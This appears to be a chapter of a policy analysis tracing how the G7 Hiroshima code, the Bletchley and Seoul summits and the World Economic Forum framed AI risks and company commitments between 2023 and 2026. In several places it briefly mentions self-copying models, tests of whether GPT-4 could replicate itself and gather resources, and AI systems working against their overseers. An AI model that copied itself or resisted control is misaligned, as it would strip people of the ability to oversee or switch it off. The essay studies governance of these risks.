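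In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) called the association possibly the first true AI lobby and said its founders wanted to help write new regulations. The association denies that it lobbies. Its founders offered to "feed into" the Hiroshima process, the OECD's work on AI risks, and trade talks between the United States and the EU. A group that supplies officials with tests and definitions can affect rules without asking anyone to vote for or against a bill.

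### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7 ministers published a first outline on 7 September, seven weeks after the White House announcement. G7 (2023) lists ten possible principles for companies developing advanced AI, and each of the eight US pledges has a counterpart among them. The companies had promised to report their models' "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", and the ministers used both expressions. However, they left out the list of dangers, and on testing they wrote only that developers should take appropriate safety measures and consider societal risks before release.

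On 30 October the G7 leaders issued the final text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It has eleven actions, all voluntary:

1. Test for risks and reduce them before and after release.
2. Watch for vulnerabilities and misuse once a system is in use.
3. Publish the system's capabilities and limits.
4. Share information and report incidents.
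5. Adopt and publish policies on governance and risk.
6. Secure models against theft and attack.
7. Help people to recognise AI-generated content.
8. Prioritise research on safety and on societal risks.
9. Apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

The governments added the eleventh action after September, when the ministers said they would keep considering copyright and data protection. They also extended the code to the most advanced systems in general, including those already on sale. In the preamble, they called it "not acceptable" to develop systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to human rights. This language resembles the "red lines" that industry members persuaded the EU's expert group to drop in 2019,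 but the code is voluntary and gives nobody the job of deciding when a company has crossed one.

Under the first action the governments set out seven risks that developers should test for. Five have a counterpart in the US pledges.

| Risk in the G7 code | Counterpart in the July pledges | What the G7 governments changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making weapons easier to develop, acquire or use | Chemical, biological and radiological risks, described in nearly the same words | Added nuclear risks and "non-state actors" |
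| Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Cyber capabilities, with the same examples | Added "offensive" |
| Risks to health and safety, including from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure | Effects of "system interaction and tool use", including control of physical equipment | Added health, safety and critical infrastructure |
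| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Models that copy themselves | Added training other models |
| Harmful bias and discrimination, or breaches of law, including on privacy and data protection | Societal risks "such as bias and discrimination" | Added breaches of law and harm to individuals and communities |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation and harm to privacy | None in the list of testing areas | New |
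| An event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community | None | New |

Shared wording is strong evidence of copying here, though it is often weak. In the item on cyberattacks, 27 consecutive words are identical, including a reminder that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". Two groups of officials would not have written that aside independently. In the item on weapons, the G7 drafters kept the series "development, design, acquisition, or use" but dropped the comma after "design", a typical copying slip. Both documents require developers to have a programme to detect insider threats "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The G7 governments also wrote that organisations "commit" to paying attention to the seven risks, although no organisation had yet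 signed the code. That verb fits a company's pledge and was probably left over from one.

The two new items came from governments. Disinformation was their chief worry in the OECD questionnaire, and the item on democratic values added it to the testing list. The origin of the chain-reaction item is less clear, but its odd phrase "an entire domain activity" reads like a translation, so a delegation that does not work in English may have proposed it.

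### Where the catastrophic risks came from

The G7 leaders had not asked about weapons or self-copying models in May, and their ministers did not mention them in September. Both appeared in the G7 code in October, in wording taken from the company pledges that the White House had published in July. The US government most likely brought that wording to the G7. It was a member, it had publicly promised to work on an international code, and its officials were finishing an executive order on AI that the president signed on the day the code came out. The companies may also have promoted the text, since the founders of the Frontier Model Forum had offered to contribute. But the G7 governments had to agree on the code, so any company suggestion needed a government to adopt it.

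The White House and the companies agreed on the wording of the pledges, and the published version does not show which of these dangers officials raised and which the companies offered to address. Officials could easily have proposed the items on weapons and cyberattacks, since governments were trying to keep biological and nuclear weapons from terrorists long before chatbots, and the pledges describe these dangers as "national security concerns". No established ministry was responsible for self-copying models, and researchers worried about them first. The Asilomar signatories, a mixture of academics and company staff, had asked in 2017 for strict controls on systems that copy themselves. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and reported that it could not do so effectively.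 At least one of the seven companies was therefore already arranging such tests by July 2023, which made it easy to promise more of them.

Most plausibly, researchers raised the concern about self-copying, developers began testing for it, and the White House brought it to the G7 along with its own concerns about weapons. The evidence for this is dates and wording. An account from one of the drafters would be stronger evidence, especially on whether other G7 governments resisted or welcomed the additions.

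This evidence partly supports the charge that companies draw governments' attention to catastrophic risks. The G7 governments set out to discuss copyright and disinformation but finished with a list of risks that begins with weapons of mass destruction, in wording that seven companies had already accepted. But the companies' list also included bias and discrimination, and the final code kept every subject in the governments' May mandate.

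The governments did, however, use weaker wording for copyright. They wrote that developers "commit" to paying attention to the seven risks but are only "encouraged" to put safeguards in place for copyrighted material. This wording suits companies that train models on other people's work, but it does not prove that they lobbied for it, because it may also have suited governments that hoped to attract such companies.

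The opposite charge, that companies steer governments away from alignment, has less support. The G7 code does not mention extinction, misalignment or loss of control, but neither did the governments' May mandate, so nobody had to remove these subjects. The closest item in the code covers models that copy themselves or train other models. Testing for self-copying is a practical part of preventing loss of control, because a model that has copied itself onto other computers would be hard to switch off. This item came from a text that companies had agreed to, and the G7 governments broadened it.

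### What companies report under the code

In the code, the G7 governments promised to introduce ways of monitoring whether companies followed it. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, they gave this task to the OECD. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, a task force of 17 organisations informed the design of the reporting form. Most were companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so many of the future respondents helped to write the questions. Twenty organisations in ten countries then tested a draft, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*.

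The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Companies answer 39 questions, in as much or as little detail as they like, on topics including risk assessment, security, incident management and the marking of AI-generated content. The first section asks how a company defines and classifies risks, which leaves it largely free to choose which of the seven risks to discuss. Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) explains that OECD staff check that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true.

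Nineteen organisations had filed reports by 23 April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, and seven Japanese companies: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. All seven had announced their participation on the day the reporting framework launched, according to *Launch of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The rest included the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, the Israeli developer AI21 and a preparatory school in South Korea.

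By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 16 of which had reported in both 2025 and 2026. Ten of the 19 organisations that filed for the first time in 2026 are French, including RATP, which runs much of the Paris transport network, and France held the G7 presidency that year. In May 2026 the OECD simplified the form to attract smaller firms and wrote separate questions for developers and users of AI. More than 50 organisations promised to complete the new version, according to OECD (2026), but fewer than half of them had a 2026 report published by the end of November. Amazon, which had filed in 2025, and Mistral were among those that did not.

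Five of the seven companies that made the first White House pledges have reported at least once under the code. Meta and Inflection have not, although Meta sat on the task force. Elon Musk's xAI has not reported either. The code has attracted many organisations that pose little catastrophic risk, while some developers of very capable models remain outside it.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside assessment. It draws on the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people, and interviews with companies, civil society groups and people who helped design the form. Some companies said that preparing a report had been useful internally because it made departments share information. The reports were less useful to outsiders. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these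 with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on a model. Bogen and colleagues concluded that the reports were hard to compare and that their intended readers were unclear. They recommended better verification and doubted that public reporting alone could ensure that companies manage risks well.

Bogen and colleagues describe a University of Tokyo study whose researchers interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and suggested ranking or scoring the reports. The organisations objected, which is understandable because a company that reports candidly might score worse than one that reports little. But without a score or an inspection, a company loses nothing by describing its practices too favourably.

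The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, is one of the Hiroshima process's partners. Its *Hiroshima AI Process* calls the process's reports a meaningful step towards accountability but says that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". In 2025 CAIDP asked the G7 leaders for enforceable rules on both present harms and loss of control, including bans on AI that violates human rights and a duty to shut down systems that escape human control.

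The OECD's own staff have been more positive. A commentary published by the OECD described the first reports as evidence of "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". But in a September 2025 summary, reposted by the New York transatlantic business chamber EACCNY, the OECD found that watermarks and similar tools remained limited beyond some large firms. Seven companies had promised to develop such tools more than two years earlier, and the tools were the part of the code that most directly addressed disinformation, the governments' chief worry.

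A voluntary code can still acquire legal force. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) argue in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that companies may write it into contracts, courts may consult it when deciding whether a developer was careless, and legislators may build it into national rules. EU legislators did reuse the list of seven risks when they completed the AI Act, so the wording that the White House and seven companies agreed on in July 2023 spread further than the reports did.

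## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023 to 2024

While G7 officials were drafting the Hiroshima code, the British government was preparing a summit on a narrower subject, the dangers of the most capable AI models. It invited China as well as the G7 countries and put loss of control on the programme.

### How Britain came to host a summit

On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The executives agreed to work with a new government taskforce on AI models, which had £100 million in initial funding. Six days later all three signed the extinction statement, and on 7 June Sunak announced the summit during a visit to Washington.

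In the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), officials cited the extinction statement and quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praising the plan. They also had commercial reasons. They ranked Britain third in AI behind the United States and China, said that leaving the EU let it act faster, and announced that the software company Palantir would put its European headquarters for AI in Britain.

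These dates are fair evidence that company chiefs helped put catastrophic risk on the British agenda. But hundreds of people had signed the extinction statement, many of them academics, and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) says policymakers "were in a state of panic" at the time. The dates do not distinguish the executives' influence from that of the researchers who signed with them.

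Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black prepared the summit for Sunak. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and chaired a government agency that funds research. Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had represented Britain in G7 and G20 talks.

The summit's subject narrowed during preparations. In June the government had promised to consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". In early September, as formal talks with other countries and leading developers began, it published five objectives, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) then limited the focus to misuse, such as a biological attack or cyberattack that AI makes easier, and loss of control over advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions".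 Officials acknowledged that their definition of frontier AI built on ones that civil society and companies already used.

Four official workshops followed between 11 and 25 October, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade association techUK. The views gathered may have "helped shape the conversation", as the government wrote in its *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*, but the government had chosen the subject before the first workshop.

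### The guest list

The UK government limited the summit to about 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused. Its list of confirmed guests, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names organisations instead of people. It has 120 entries, not counting the hosts: 46 from academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 governments and 7 international bodies, such as the OECD and the United Nations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States and that 34 were technology companies.

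Most members of the largest group were universities and research institutes, but it also included the agency that Clifford chaired and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, which builds its own AI models. Its campaigning and policy groups came from both sides of the dispute over risk. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute work mainly on present harms, while the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience work mainly on catastrophic ones. Neither Amnesty International nor any trade union is on the list. Michael Frank, writing for the Washington think tank CSIS, reported in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that most of the civil society groups in town for the summit met at the British Library instead.

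On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. It names no civil society group, and China was absent. So critics of the companies could join the first day's discussion of dangers, but the statement on testing came from governments and the firms whose models those governments wanted to test.

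### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States, China, India and Brazil all signed.

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration wrote in its central sentence that the most capable general-purpose models may pose substantial risks through intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase covers both misalignment and loss of control. Governments had written nothing like this in the 2019 OECD principles or in the G7 code published two days before the declaration.

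The wording is weaker than in the British brief. The organisers had written of "loss of control", which is an event, whereas "issues of control" could be anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can switch off. The governments wrote that these risks exist partly because the capabilities of the models "are not fully understood". The natural remedy for ignorance is research, which is most of what they agreed to. They could also have named competition between developers as a cause, as the Asilomar signatories did when they warned against a race that cuts corners on safety. That would have been a reason to limit the developers.

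In their strongest phrase, the governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The word "unintentional" extends the possibility of catastrophe from misuse to failures of control. They did not mention extinction or existential risk, and participants were fairly calm about the systems of the day. Frank quotes the official summary of the session on loss of control, which described current systems as "relatively easily controlled". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's taskforce, told the meeting that participants held a wide range of beliefs about how certain and severe the risks were, Computer Weekly reported.

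Bias and privacy come earlier in the text, in a passage on AI in housing, employment, health and justice. The governments listed human rights, fairness, "bias mitigation, privacy and data protection" among the issues to address, and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of doing so. But they left this work to existing forums. Both items on their own agenda concerned frontier AI: building a shared scientific understanding of its risks, and developing policies in each country to manage them. They called understanding and acting on frontier risks "especially urgent".

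The declaration created no legal duty. The signatories said that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans, as suited the context. Each government could choose its own rules, and the signatories said that all of them should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

### Criticism from both sides

Kamala Harris, the US vice president and a guest at the summit, was one of the sharpest critics of its narrow focus. In a speech at the American embassy on the first day, she described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "Is that not existential for him?" AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* argued that wealthy interests already promoted the subject of frontier risk, and that a government could have been a counterweight instead of adding to their influence.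 It acknowledged that well-meaning technologists naturally find the newest systems more interesting than duller and more immediate harms.

The organisers had already written in their introduction that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias, discrimination or the loss of jobs to automation. They thought national governments and bodies such as the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe could deal with these best, and they wanted the summit to complement that work, not duplicate it. For Britain, they pointed to the government's white paper on AI regulation.

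The international half of this reply was sound, because the G7 governments had just finished a code that covered disinformation and bias, and no comparable body was discussing loss of control. The domestic half was weaker, because the white paper relied on existing regulators and proposed no new AI law. One of the summit's four sessions on risk dealt with AI's effects on society, including discrimination, jobs and elections, so the summit did not ignore present harms altogether. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, made the more accurate criticism that such subjects were never at the centre of the agenda.

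Connor Leahy, chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety company on the guest list, attacked the summit from the opposite direction. He had signed the March letter calling for a pause. He accepted that the dangers were catastrophic, but said companies were capturing the summit to avoid real regulation.

The results partly fit this accusation. The agreement on testing was voluntary, and companies were slow to act on it. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). But the lack of regulation can be explained without capture at the summit. Sunak's government had chosen what it called an "agile" approach in its white paper, months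 before it planned the summit, and it described that approach to the three chief executives when they met in May. Companies may have influenced the white paper too, but that influence would have come through a different forum.

UKTN's opinion piece *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) argued that governments should take people like Sam Altman of OpenAI and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at their word when they warn of danger. The argument is stronger for Hinton, who had left Google that spring, than for Altman, whose company stood to gain or lose from whatever rules followed.

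### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The agenda was broader than at Bletchley, with governments stressing innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, and these two themes grew at the later summits. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the declaration. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not. On the second day, ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

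The companies' promises were more specific. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces them in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations from the United States, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea, Canada and China signed at the summit. They first reaffirmed the eight White House pledges of July 2023, again using the phrase "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and then promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Eight numbered clauses set out what this involves.

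Clause I requires a company to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Suppose a developer decides that it would be intolerable for its model to give a novice enough help to make a dangerous virus. Clause II requires the developer to set that threshold, explain how it chose it, and monitor how close the model is to crossing it. Clause III requires it to explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft. Clause IV requires it to state in advance what it will do if the model reaches the threshold, and allows it to continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk that low.

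The remaining clauses support these. Companies will keep improving their methods (V) and assign staff and resources to the work (VI). They will tell the public how they carry it out, except where this would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and will share more with governments (VII). They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge the risks (VIII).

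Clause IV goes further than the White House pledges or the G7 code, neither of which includes a promise to stop at a level of danger fixed in advance. If a regulator could enforce it, it would place the greatest burden on the companies with the most capable models. But the company chooses the risks, sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. The text gives no examples of severe risks and does not mention weapons or loss of control, so a company could write a framework that covers weapons but leaves out loss of control.

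The promise also suited the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies of this kind before the summit, so keeping the promise required more of their competitors than of them. This doesn't make the clauses bad, because part of the problem they address is competitors who skip safety testing.

### Who kept the promise

Four more organisations signed later, making 20. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the team that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, has counted the published frameworks. Its *Common Elements* (2025), released a month after the deadline, found 12. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found in November that eight of the 20 signatories still had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows who they were.

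| Framework on severe risks | Signed in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published only a related document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Publishing a document was only part of the promise. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, concluded shortly after the deadline that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept it. Journal of Cyber Policy published the group's press release as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). xAI's first published framework was a draft.

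The most detailed study of the frameworks' contents comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that a young industry could hardly match aviation, so they also calculated what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices their competitors already use.

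Several of the weaknesses concern the Seoul clauses. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, which is the purpose of clause II. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most used phrases like "may consider" when discussing pausing development, which is the purpose of clause IV. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow. Some had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, although signatories had promised to explain changes. The study graded only what companies wrote, so a company with a vague document may still be careful in practice.

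Stelling and colleagues also found that the measures against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped", with companies mostly describing open research questions. This is the best evidence from the two summits for the charge that companies steer away from alignment, since governments had named the subject at Bletchley and companies had signed a promise about severe risks six months later. A more innocent explanation is that companies know how to filter requests about viruses and lock up model weights, but nobody yet has a reliable way to control a system that works against its overseers. Companies that admit this in their frameworks are at least being honest. This does not excuse the missing thresholds, because a company can decide when to stop without knowing how to solve the problem.

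Outside checks on the frameworks are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardised external audits, and cites a study that found uneven compliance with earlier voluntary pledges. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on safety more generally, gave its highest grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Two of those three had signed in Seoul. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so it probably grades harshly, but that would not explain the differences between companies. Since the Seoul summit, legislators in the EU and California have given such frameworks legal weight.

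### The scientific report and the safety institutes

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK government said Yoshua Bengio would lead it, supported by a group of academics and advised by a panel with representatives of the participating countries. The assessment became the International AI Safety Report, with an interim version in time for Seoul and full editions in 2025 and 2026. The report's scope was at first broader than the summit's, and Bengio's team dropped bias and privacy only in the 2026 edition.

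Sunak used the summit to launch a permanent AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce and tests advanced models. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to an international network of such institutes.

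The institutes have survived changes of government in both countries, but neither still has "safety" in its name. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. The international network, too, is now devoted to measurement and evaluation. In Britain, at least, the change removed bias, a present harm, from the institute's work while keeping weapons and cyberattacks.

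Companies first gave the institutes access by agreement, and governments are still making such agreements. In June 2026 South Korea's institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, as the institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan had already done. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that the two will exchange technical information and develop safety tests suited to the Korean language and society.

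## The World Economic Forum, 2016 to 2026

The World Economic Forum does not ask governments to sign anything, whereas they had to agree on every sentence of the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Besides the Davos meeting, the Forum runs working groups throughout the year and publishes reports under its own name. Its best-known report is a yearly ranking of global risks, which has included AI for several years.

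### From the Fourth Industrial Revolution to an AI alliance

The Forum's theme for Davos in January 2016 was the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Its founder, Klaus Schwab, used the phrase for a wave of new technologies, including AI, robotics and gene editing, that he expected to change work and daily life as much as steam power or electricity had. The theme placed AI within a familiar view of technology, in which machines disrupt industries and governments help people adapt. In this view, the main danger is adapting too slowly and the remedies are training and investment, with little emphasis on testing a technology before release or being able to switch it off.

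The name is still used by a network of more than 20 centres that promote new technologies through cooperation between companies and governments, according to the World Economic Forum. Its work on quantum computing shows how a Forum document can reach a government. The Forum wrote a *Quantum Economy Blueprint* for officials who want a national quantum strategy. By its own account, Saudi Arabia, which has one of the centres, became the first country to try it out in 2025, as a development plan rather than a law.

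The Forum launched its main body on AI, the AI Governance Alliance, in June 2023, weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. The alliance has 603 members from more than 500 organisations, according to the Forum. A much smaller steering committee advises on and reviews its publications. According to the Forum's *Our Partners*, the committee includes Kent Walker of Google, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Anna Makanju of OpenAI, an executive from the chipmaker Qualcomm, an Oxford professor of cybersecurity, and ministers from Rwanda and Singapore. Three of the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum therefore help review the alliance's papers, alongside ministers who may later use them.

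IBM and Accenture, which sell AI systems and advice on using them, were "knowledge partners" that led the AI Governance Alliance together with the Forum, according to the Technical University of Munich. The alliance began with three workstreams, on safe systems, responsible applications, and governance and regulation. Li's *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies* describes the alliance's first three papers, which made recommendations on building secure systems and sharing AI's benefits more widely. In October 2024 the alliance published a longer report on policy and regulation for generative AI.

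Safety has since become less visible in its programme. The Forum has renamed the body the AI Global Alliance (World Economic Forum, *AI Global Alliance*). In its annual report for 2025–2026, the Forum describes each of the alliance's current projects in a sentence, and none of these descriptions contains the word "safety" or "risk". The projects cover AI's energy use, companies that reorganise themselves around AI, the use of AI in industry and government, a platform for successful applications, regional competitiveness, the capabilities of the newest systems, and governance. *AI at Work*, a paper the Forum released at Davos in January 2026, is about how more than 20 large technology companies are reorganising their own work.

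The one-sentence descriptions show what the Forum wants to advertise, and a group working on "frontier AI systems" may well discuss safety. Still, critics of company-led venues would predict this shift from safety to growth. Government summits shifted the same way in these years, so the companies on the steering committee may not have caused it.

Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, joined the alliance's steering committee. In a statement carried by DT Next, he called the collaboration "instrumental" in spreading the benefits of AI and mentioned plans for an AI roadmap. He spoke of access and inclusion but did not name a policy that the alliance had changed.

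### How the Forum makes its risk ranking

The Forum has published its *Global Risks Report* every year since 2006. The *Global Risks Report 2026* came out a few days before the Davos meeting. The Forum produced earlier editions with the insurance broker Marsh and the insurer Zurich, but its staff produced this one alone. Insurers gain when executives worry about risk, but this gives them no obvious reason to emphasize one AI danger over another.

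The staff consulted 161 people in interviews and workshops and had a 25-member advisory board. According to the World Economic Forum, the board included academics, the head of Oxfam International, and representatives of Marsh, Zurich and the Indian software company Infosys. The staff also thanked about 80 chief risk officers, mostly from banks, insurers and industrial companies. None of the board members or risk officers came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. The leading AI developers seem to have been much less involved in this report than in the alliance, although their employees may have answered the survey.

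The Forum bases the ranking on a survey of its own network of experts. It received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and used 1,302, after removing duplicates, responses completed in under two minutes and those without real answers. Of these 1,302 respondents, 38% worked in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society, 10% in government and 10% in international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or North America.

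Respondents saw a fixed list of 33 global risks, from earthquakes to inflation, and could name a risk they thought was missing. The Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. In the main question, respondents rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Only 1,105 people answered this part. According to the Forum, staff then took a simple average for each risk and ranked the averages.

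This method works badly for dangers that some experts consider catastrophic and others consider far-fetched. Suppose ten people rate loss of control of AI. One expects a disaster and gives it 7, while the other nine expect little and give it 2. The average is 2.5, far below an ordinary problem that all ten rate 4. The scale also stops at 7, so a respondent who gives a deep recession 7 cannot rate human extinction any higher. And the phrase "likely impact" leaves respondents to decide whether to give a terrible event a lower score because it is improbable.

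A separate question asked respondents to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. The staff ranked the answers by number of votes, so a committed minority could push a risk up the list. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 8th, with 4% of the votes, or about 50 people. AI entered this top ten for the first time in recent editions. The same respondents ranked AI 30th of 33 risks for the two years to 2028. Some of that gap may reflect what people believe, but much of it probably comes from counting votes for one ranking and averaging scores for the other.

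### Misinformation and AI in three editions

Misinformation ranked first in the 2024 edition. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) linked this ranking to generative AI and to elections in which almost three billion people could vote. Misinformation ranked first again in the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), but a year later "geoeconomic confrontation", meaning tariffs, sanctions and similar measures, took first place. The table gives the ranks of both risks by severity.

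| Edition | Misinformation and disinformation, two years | Misinformation and disinformation, ten years | Adverse outcomes of AI, two years | Adverse outcomes of AI, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1st | 5th | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 1st | 5th | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 4th | 30th | 5th |

The pattern has changed little. Respondents rank misinformation near the top at both the two-year and ten-year horizons, and AI near the bottom at two years but near the top at ten. AI rises further between the two horizons than any other risk on the 2026 list. Changes of one or two places from year to year mean little, because the number of respondents varied widely. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) gives 1,490 for the 2024 edition, while the 2025 edition had just over 900.

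AI's two-year rank stayed at about 30th between the first and last of these surveys, even though AI systems became far more capable and hundreds of millions of people began to use them. In *3 surprising findings in this year's Global Risks Report*, Atkinson and Markovitz (2025), who both work for the Forum, asked whether respondents were underestimating how quickly harm from AI might arrive.

Business executives, who were asked a different question, were more worried about AI. Between March and June 2025, the Forum asked over 11,000 of them in 116 economies which five risks most threatened their own country in the next two years. AI ranked first in three countries, in the top five in 20, and fourth in South-Eastern Asia. Asking about their own country, rather than about global risks, may have led them to think of jobs and local firms instead of wars and floods.

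### One danger under several headings

The list itself explains part of the low two-year rank. The Forum defines "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as the negative consequences, intended or not, of advances in AI for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Read literally, this covers everything from a biased loan decision to the end of civilisation. But many of the consequences also belong under other headings:

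| Harm involving AI | Other heading on the Forum's list |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes of politicians | Misinformation and disinformation |
| Automated hacking or fraud | Cyber insecurity |
| Jobs lost to automation | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment |
| Facial recognition of protesters | Censorship and surveillance |
| Discrimination or breaches of privacy | Erosion of human rights and/or civic freedoms |
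| Autonomous weapons | State-based armed conflict |
| AI help in making a virus | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards |
| A few firms controlling chips and models | Concentration of strategic resources and technologies |

Someone who fears deepfakes could give a high score to misinformation, to AI, or to both. The World Economic Forum acknowledged this overlap when it explained AI's 30th place, writing that respondents regard the dangers of AI either as "still relatively distant" or as part of more immediate problems, including armed conflict and misinformation. The first explanation would mean that respondents are relaxed about AI in the near future, while the second would mean that they are already worried about it and have recorded that worry under other risks.

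The survey has some evidence for the second. In another part, respondents saw ten risks drawn at random from the list and, for each one, chose up to five others it would trigger. In the 2025 edition they picked AI as one of the main causes of misinformation, and the 2026 edition lists misinformation and cyber insecurity among the risks most closely tied to AI. The people who ranked AI 30th therefore thought it contributed to the risks they ranked 2nd and 6th.

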